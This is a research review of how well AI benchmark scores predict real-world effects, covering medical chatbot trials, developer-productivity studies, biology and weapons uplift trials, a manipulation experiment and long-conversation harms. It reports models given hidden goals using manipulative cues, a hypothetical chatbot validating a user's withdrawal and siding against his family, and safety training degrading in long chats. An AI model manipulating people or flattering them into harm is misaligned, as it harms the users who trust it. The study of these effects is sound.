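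Participants had a short list of mostly wrong suggestions and little basis for choosing among them, so it would be unfair to blame them for ignoring good advice. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. A reviewer who checked only whether the right condition appeared somewhere in the conversation would have passed many exchanges that left the participant with the wrong one.

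The researchers then read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these participants added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. Twice, a model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Another reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One model recommended that a participant in Britain call a partial US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

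In one pair of transcripts, two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, which was dangerous advice. Bean and colleagues present the difference as inconsistency, but only the participant who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, so the case also shows that a chatbot can miss an important detail by answering too soon.

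How participants used the models also mattered. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be. Two seemed to judge the advice as they would a person's, and one of them said the AI had "seemed pretty confident". But some participants used the models well. One, with a kidney stone scenario, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right answer.

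### What exam scores predicted

Developers often cite medical exam results as evidence of a model's competence. Bean and colleagues therefore took 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. They compared each model's exam score on a topic with how well participants did using that model for the matching scenario.

The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human candidate. Participants' accuracy at naming conditions was lower than the model's exam score in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and for the level of care it was lower in 26. In several cases the model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it succeeded. High exam scores did not reliably go with better results for participants either. (A rerun of the trial with simulated users,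 language models that played the patients, was also a poor guide.)

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap. Only six of the exam questions dealt with tinnitus and ten with bleeding around the brain, so a single answer could move a topic's score by 10 points or more. More questions might have revealed some correlation, but the gap between scores of 80% and success rates below 20% would still be hard to explain away.

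Exam scores can also overstate a model's ability, even before any user is involved. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) reports that scores on medical questions fell by 10 to 26 points when researchers removed the multiple-choice options. A model can choose the right option partly by ruling out the wrong ones, but patients don't provide a list of options.

These results support Ibrahim and colleagues' claim that tests of a system's output do not measure its effects on people. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2026), Adam Mahdi, a senior author of the trial, argues that standardised tests alone cannot show that such systems are safe for the public. He compares the testing he wants to clinical trials of new medicines, although a medicine stays the same during its trial and chatbot companies replace their models every few months.

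### Invented symptoms, small payments and old models

The Oxford participants did not have the symptoms they described. They had only a page of text to consult, so they could not notice, as a real patient might, that the pain gets worse after meals. But the page gave them all the relevant facts in plain language, which is more help than most patients get. Real symptoms also bring fear and urgency, which could make people more careful or less. So it is unclear whether the invented cases made the models look better or worse than they would with real patients at home.

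*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment by Google, in which 13,917 people discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot in the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot, all built on Google's Gemini model. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions the model chose.

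For participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the researchers checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Whether the questions came from medical training or from the model made no significant difference. The higher accuracy supports the Oxford finding that people leave out important facts, and suggests that a chatbot can recover many of them by asking.

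In 517 of the conversations, the chatbot's suggestions were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same transcripts. The clinicians couldn't ask questions, so this was not a comparison with a visit to the doctor. More importantly, Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's diagnosis rather than the user's decision. A patient given five suggestions, including the right one, may still face the choice that people in the Oxford trial struggled with.

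Payment is another possible weakness. Each Oxford participant received £2.25, and someone who wants to finish quickly may type one vague sentence and copy down the first condition in the reply. But the control group was paid the same and did better. Low effort could explain why everyone's results were poor, but it explains the difference between the groups only if it does more damage in a conversation than in a web search. It might, because a chatbot's reply depends on what the user types, while a health website lists the warning signs regardless. People who are tired or in a hurry at home may make just as little effort.

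The age of the models is the most serious objection. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) came out on 9 February 2026, almost 16 months later. By then OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-5 models. Any trial that recruits people, analyses their answers and goes through peer review is likely to describe a product that many users have already stopped using.

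More medical knowledge alone would probably not have changed the main result, because the models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time. Newer models might ask better questions or explain their answers more clearly, but the Oxford trial can't show whether they do. The models in the trial had more room to improve at choosing the level of care than at naming conditions. However, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, which tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, found no overall improvement from older models to newer ones. The best result, 78%, came from o1-mini, which was not the newest model tested. That study had no human users and doesn't cover the latest models.

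Some trials have found that people do better with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials with physicians. In 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In 2025, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved their diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Even in the two successful trials, physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, so they were not making full use of the models' abilities. Physicians know which facts to enter and can recognise a poor suggestion, which may be why they benefited when the public in the Oxford trial did not. Expertise is not always necessary, however. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices with leading models beat novices without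 them on seven of eight benchmarks, though the models alone often did better.

For members of the public with a medical question, the design of the tool may matter as much as the model. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) had laypeople decide what care a case needed before and after using either a language model or a symptom-checking app. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with the app, but showed no real change with the language model (54.8% to 54.2%). They chose an app that performed well, so the result does not apply to every symptom checker, but it does show that software can help ordinary people make better decisions.

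Two more trials may add evidence. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes a trial that compared a language model with a search engine. It had 6,360 participants and was completed in July 2025. *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, describes a trial that was still recruiting in July 2026. It compares an ordinary chat interface with a structured one meant to stop people from leaving out symptoms and misreading advice. If the structured interface helps, developers could reduce the losses found at Oxford without waiting for a better model.

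For now, the 34.5% can't be taken as the success rate of today's chatbots, but higher exam scores don't show that newer models have solved the problem.

### Software developers who misjudged their own speed

The public may do badly with AI because it lacks expertise. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied experts instead. They recruited 16 software developers who had worked on the projects in the study for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions.

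The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could use AI, developers were free to choose any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so they could not choose easier tasks for one condition.

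On average, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected the opposite, and still believed the opposite when the study was over. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the averages work out as follows:

- Before starting, developers predicted that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes.
- Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it to 80 minutes.
- The measured time was 119 minutes.

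Outside experts were even further off. Economics specialists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

The study included only 16 developers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by reviewing 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for ten others. They stress that many causes were specific to this setting, and that the result does not show that AI is unhelpful for other programmers or other kinds of work.

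The steps from the health example may help explain the slowdown. A developer with five years on a project knows a lot that is not in the code, and it takes time to explain this to a model and to check what the model writes. For a task the developer could do quickly alone, this extra work may take more time than the model saves. Experts are best able to judge a model's answers, but they are not guaranteed to benefit because they may also have the least need for them.

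The trial also shows why a company can't rely on users to report whether its product helps them. The developers were professionals judging familiar work, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. In the Oxford study, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although the model had not improved their answers.

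### The follow-up of 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

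METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose that all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the tasks for which AI makes no difference, the trial will measure no saving.

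The study had other problems. The researchers cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps) and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

METR therefore calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. An independent analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speed-up at about 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR suggests that recent models speed developers up materially, but acknowledges that the trial's method has become unreliable. A speed-up seems fairly likely,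 given how many developers no longer want to work without these tools, although the original trial gives reason not to treat their enthusiasm as a measurement.

The objection about outdated trials is a strong one here. Anyone who cited the 19% slowdown in early 2026 as a fact about current tools was probably wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect. The repeat trial also had a problem that faster publication would not solve, because once people depend on a tool, it is hard to find a fair sample willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks assigned to developers. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most, but they would be less like the developers' own work.

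### When the system needs little from its user

The argument so far depends on the user doing much of the work, so it is weaker when a system can complete a task with little human input. If an agent can find the code behind a bug, change it and test the result, the developer has less to explain and fewer suggestions to interpret. A test of the agent alone is then a better guide to what the developer will get.

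One developer in METR's second trial described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If that estimate is right, AI cuts the time for those tasks by 90%, and the trial never recorded that saving. The physician trials also suggest that a doctor's help adds little to the model's performance, at least on the tasks in those tests, because the model did as well alone as with that help.

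Someone still has to check the work that a model helps produce. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. The data are observational, so AI may not have caused all of the growth. But they suggest that the time a developer saves writing code can be offset by extra time spent checking and repairing it, often by someone else.

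The health chatbot could also take over some of its users' work by asking about symptoms instead of waiting to hear about them, and by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list. But the man with chest pain still has to open the app, answer truthfully and decide whether to trust the advice. To judge how far to rely on its baseline scores, the company can work out which steps it has left to the patient and test those steps with people.

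## Whether harmful output changes what people do

A chatbot's dangerous answers may not help people with bad intentions, just as its good answers often don't help patients. Suppose an adversarial tester gets the health chatbot to write an advertisement for a fake cancer cure, and an oncologist confirms that a patient who believed it could die. They have found a failure for the company to fix, but they haven't shown that the chatbot would lead to more fraud. A fraudster could write the advertisement himself or copy one from the internet, and he would still need a product, a website and a way to take payments.

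### Measuring the difference a system makes

An uplift trial can measure added harm as well as added benefit. If a share p₁ of people succeed with access to the system and a share p₀ succeed without it, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀

Many studies report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead, which can give a very different impression. Suppose the chatbot raises the share of would-be fraudsters who succeed from 10% to 13%. The ratio is only 1.3, but 1,000 fraudsters would commit 30 more successful frauds. If the chatbot raises the share from 0.1% to 0.5%, the ratio is 5, but they would commit only four more successful frauds. A "fivefold uplift" means little unless we also know how often people succeed without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that readers can't tell from the word "uplift" how researchers designed a study, what quantity they estimated,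 or even whether AI helped or hindered.

An uplift trial estimates both shares by randomly assigning people to work with or without the system. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a difference in their results that is too large to be chance probably comes from the system. The participants should resemble the people in the threat model, because results from students may be a poor guide to what a professional chemist could do with the same system.

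The control group should use whatever people would use if the system did not exist, usually the internet. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, warns that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, especially if the study pays bonuses for good results. If a fifth of them do so and get the full benefit, the measured difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth.

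Researchers can't ask people to carry out an attack, so they have to use a substitute task, such as writing a plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial at Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric. Of the seven developers the indicator compares, only Anthropic was listed with a human uplift trial.

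Such a trial measures the quality of a document. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. A single serious mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent plan, so a score 2.5 times as high does not make a plan 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

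Finally, a trial needs enough statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. Suppose three of five people succeed with AI and one of five succeeds without it. AI appears to have tripled the success rate, but if the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time. Several early trials were about this small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that it lacked the power to produce statistically significant results.

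### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three of the tasks that formed a core sequence.

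The control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools on the study's computers and network. The other group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. After that, staff gave them no technical help. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group it came from.

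Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

Success rates were higher with language models on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the control group completed. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1 (no effect). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves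 less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Success on the core sequence doesn't capture this progress, which could matter outside a trial if people had more than eight weeks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems fair given the evidence as a whole.

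### How far the laboratory result extends

The trial's main weakness is its low completion rates. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 153 people would have been enough to detect a difference of that size. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. If AI had nearly doubled that rate, to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

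Several people still lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the trial's results, one of its authors writes in a post for METR (2026). Biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

The low success rate in the control group is useful because people had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. It also helps to interpret future trials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions, but it makes sense that the likelihood of an outbreak would rise less than the uplift, since novices with AI account for only part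 of the risk.

The choice of outcome made a large difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or worked on problems at a computer, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The study used many of the same models as the laboratory trial. The participants and measures differed, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable, but an organisation that had run only this study would probably have expected far more success in the laboratory.

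One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which people learn by watching and doing. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer another explanation, based on participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose an approach at the computer before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

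Bad advice from the models may therefore explain some of the failures that looked like a lack of practical skill. Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 12 (41%) succeeded, although those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the team identified, and they expect that uplift could be greater in future trials.

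That is a good reason not to assume the result holds for current models. But the newer models' better answers are evidence only about output, and the trial was needed because output and results can differ. Only another trial could show how much more novices would now achieve. The first one cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR's post suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether faster tests are still a good guide.

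### Evidence about skilled actors

The laboratory trial tested only novices working alone. A trained biologist might get much more help from the same AI model, because she knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. She might also get less, because she already knows most of the information it could provide.

Anthropic has published assessments that cover more capable actors. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A "CB-1" model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a "CB-2" model could substitute for the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".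 In September, Anthropic reached the same judgement about the thresholds for its successor, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic's warning that a model could meaningfully help people with basic training does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial in which novices did no better with AI. The models in the trial were about a year older. Hong and colleagues also counted how many people succeeded, while Anthropic judged what a model could enable someone to do. A developer that has to choose safeguards before release has good reason to be cautious, since underestimating the risk could do far more harm than overestimating it.

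MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, finds that the CB-2 decision depends mostly on red teaming, in which the model failed to show expert-level judgement and ideas. The review estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Experts are much better than novices at telling whether a model's suggestions are sound. But to judge how much a model would help a skilled team, they have to estimate the difference between working with it and without it, and experienced software developers have been wrong about whether AI helped or hindered their own work.

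*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a controlled trial by Anthropic from 2024, in which 30 experts showed no significant uplift from Claude 3. That model is far too old to settle the question for Mythos 5.1. According to METR's post, laboratory trials with experts would be harder to run than the one with novices because expert teams are harder to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for research that nobody has done before. For now, the best evidence about novices comes from an observed outcome, while the evidence about skilled actors relies much more on expert opinion about newer models.

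### Manipulative language and changed minds

Someone who misuses an AI system wants to do harm and has to use the system's help successfully, but with manipulation, the person talking to the system is the one who may be harmed. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Ibrahim and Weidinger, measured both how often a model used manipulative language and whether people changed their minds.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the health experiments, for example, participants chose between two invented supplements, one stronger but more likely to cause side effects. Everyone stated a preference on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side, while the rest discussed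 the topic with the model for at least five turns.

In both versions of the experiment, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one, it was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. In the other, its instructions did not mention these techniques and prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing misinformation.

Akbulut and colleagues took two separate measurements. To measure manipulation attempts, a language model searched the replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They checked this judge against human annotations and used it only on the policy conversations, where they had validated it. To measure effects, they recorded whether participants became more sure of their position or switched sides, and whether they would act on it. In the policy experiments, for instance, participants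 could agree to sign a petition or donate part of their bonus payment to a campaign group. (The group was invented, as participants learned afterwards.)

With explicit instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% without them. The effects on participants followed a different pattern:

| Topic | Conversation with the model compared with cards | Explicit instructions compared with none |
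|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more beliefs and won more agreement to sign petitions | No significant difference |
| Finance | Changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more beliefs, but no significant difference in switched sides or investment |
| Health | Mixed effects on beliefs, no significant effect on actions | Made more people switch sides |

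When told to use manipulative cues in conversations about public policy, the model used them more than three times as often but changed no more minds. This was the only topic with data on both cues and changed minds. The experiments averaged more than 3,300 participants per topic, so a large difference would probably have shown up. The finance and health results suggest that instructions to manipulate can sometimes make a model more effective, but Akbulut and colleagues did not count cues in those conversations.

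Individual cues also had mixed associations with the outcomes. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the world around them. These correlations don't show that frightening people backfires, because the model may have used appeals to fear or guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these results for the number of comparisons, and they revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

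Results in one setting did not reliably predict results in another. The model had the most influence in finance and the least in health, and participants in India often responded differently from those in the other two countries. The comparison condition may explain part of the difference between topics, because the cards in the health experiments were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive.

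The effects also include honest persuasion, because someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument counts the same as someone who gives in to false urgency. So the model's ability to change minds with few cues may partly reflect sound arguments, though it made them in pursuit of a goal the participant didn't know about. The experiments also had no version in which the model had no goal beyond being helpful, so they don't measure how often an ordinary chatbot manipulates its users. The stakes were a small bonus and an invented product, much lower than in decisions about savings or medical treatment.

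### Which way baseline tests err

Baseline tests of the models from 2025 overstated the danger of misuse by novices. Those models had beaten experts on biology benchmarks but gave beginners little help in a laboratory. A person who receives a dangerous answer may not understand it, may not be able to act on it, or could have found it elsewhere. It is unknown whether the tests overstate or understate the danger from skilled actors. An expert might make something useful from a flawed answer that a tester would dismiss, in which case the tests would understate the danger.

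A manipulation test that counts cues can understate the danger of a model that changes people's minds without using any of the listed cues, and exaggerate the danger of one that often appeals to fear but persuades nobody. Harm from manipulation doesn't depend on the user's skill, so there is no reason to expect the overstatement seen with novices in the laboratory.

Dividing every test result by a fixed number would not correct for all this, because it would leave the ratios between results unchanged. The uplift of 4.16 on written and computer tasks was about three times the estimated 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, so a developer might divide by three. In the policy conversations, this would reduce the cue rates of 30.3% and 8.8% to about 10% and 3%. The first version of the model would still look more than three times as dangerous as the second, although the two had similar effects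 on people.

The company behind the health chatbot would therefore need a separate trial for each kind of harm. For fraud, it could compare how convincing people's fake advertisements are with and without the chatbot's help. For manipulation, it could measure whether patients choose a different treatment after a conversation in which the chatbot is used to sell something.

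## Harms that develop over long conversations and repeated use

Google DeepMind asked people in its manipulation experiments to talk to a model for as few as five turns. Outside experiments, many people return to the same chatbot for months, and some conversations run to hundreds of messages. Harm can then develop in three ways that tests of single answers do not reveal.

A chatbot's behaviour can change as a conversation grows because the model receives the conversation so far as part of its input. The model usually learns nothing permanent from the chat. In their paper on interaction harms, Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes express human-like desires only after several turns.

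The user can also change from one conversation to the next, even if the model stays the same. Someone who gets a sympathetic answer every evening may come to expect one and start to find friends demanding by comparison.

The user and the model can adapt to each other. For example, when a man tells a chatbot about his troubles, it can use the details to give more personal support, which encourages him to tell it more. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship or romance), describes participants who expressed dependence after disclosing their problems and receiving support.

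### Four replies that would pass review

Suppose a man tells the health chatbot that he panicked on a crowded train and got off early. It replies that this sounds frightening, and that it's fine to step away when he feels overwhelmed. A week later he writes that he now drives to work, and the chatbot says it is glad he has found a way to make his mornings calmer. In the third week he writes that he turned down a friend's birthday dinner because the restaurant would be busy. The chatbot tells him that a good friend will understand. In the fourth week he writes that his sister says he is hiding at home and should see a doctor. The chatbot replies that it can hurt when family members don't see how hard he is trying, and that he can talk to it at any time.

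Each of these replies would probably pass review on its own, like the replies to the woman who wrote about her anxiety every evening. But over a month the chatbot has approved every step of the man's withdrawal from ordinary life and sided with him against the one person who suggested a doctor. Avoiding a feared situation tends to make the fear last, so a psychologist who read all four replies together would be worried.

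The company could look for changes in the model by running long conversations and grading the late replies as well as the early ones. The company would have to follow real people over time to find out whether the man now goes out less because of the chatbot.

### Safeguards in long conversations

The best documentary evidence that models change within a conversation comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

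OpenAI's acknowledgment is good evidence that the problem existed, because a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. But OpenAI did not say how often the problem occurred or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

OpenAI's statement followed news of a lawsuit, according to the Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* (Edwards, 2025). Matt and Maria Raine had sued over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI described a general weakness but did not say that it had affected Adam's conversations. Whether it did, and whether ChatGPT contributed to his death, are questions for a court.

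OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. The court had not yet assigned a judge to coordinate them, and lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that early filings often leave out relevant facts. The company has an obvious interest in this, but a complaint does give only one side's account. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of how often ChatGPT causes harm, because more than 900 million people used it each week and some of them would have had a crisis whatever it told them.

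According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed large improvements in October 2025, saying that an updated model was more than 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. The figure's meaning depends on what the company counted. If 95% of whole conversations went well, one in 20 went wrong. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, a 50-reply conversation would have only a 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% chance of containing no failure.

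In 2026, OpenAI reported on "safety summaries", which give the model safety-related context for a sensitive conversation. In the company's own tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI still said that recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. It has also begun to test models in long simulated conversations about mental health.

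### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Those safeguards are for acute danger. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of slower effects, such as loneliness and dependence.

In the first study, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025) used a language model to classify more than 3 million conversations, so that no person had to read them. They focused on a voice mode in which users speak to ChatGPT. They used 25 classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, requests for support, and pet names.

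Phang and colleagues found that emotional use of ChatGPT was highly concentrated. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional use, while a small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. Only a minority of the 4,076 users surveyed considered ChatGPT a friend. An average over all users would therefore reveal little about the people most likely to become dependent. The researchers also followed heavy users for up to three months. Signs of emotional use stayed level or declined for most of them but became more common for a few, and the researchers could not tell whether the model or something in those users' lives had caused the increase.

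The second study was a randomised trial, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

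The trial used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that seems compulsive or unhealthy. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. The first version of the paper reported some advantages for voice over text after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more, whichever group they were in.

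The revision matters because the researchers randomised only the voice and the topic. Participants chose how long to chat, so the link with heavy use is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than a difference between the randomised groups would have been.

### Did heavy use cause the harm?

*Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary by Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues on the first version of the trial, argues that people who were already lonely or distressed may have turned to the chatbot more, rather than heavier use making them lonelier. Participants used it for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Ophir and colleagues doubt that such short conversations could make people noticeably lonelier.

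They also point out that the effects were small. In one of the main analyses, the largest effect involving time spent and the topic of conversation corresponded to a correlation of about 0.05, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation in an outcome. Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end far better, with a standardised coefficient of 0.877.

One of their examples is less convincing because Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial loneliness. They imagine a very lonely man who uses the chatbot a lot and whose loneliness score falls from 32 to 22. They suggest that the analysis would link his heavy use to loneliness and miss his improvement, because he is still lonelier than most participants. But with the adjustment, he would be less lonely than predicted, so his result would count in the chatbot's favour.

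Their broader objection still holds, because adjusting for the starting score can't account for what happens later. If a participant's relationship ends in the second week, he may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot makes no difference to his loneliness. Fang has herself warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

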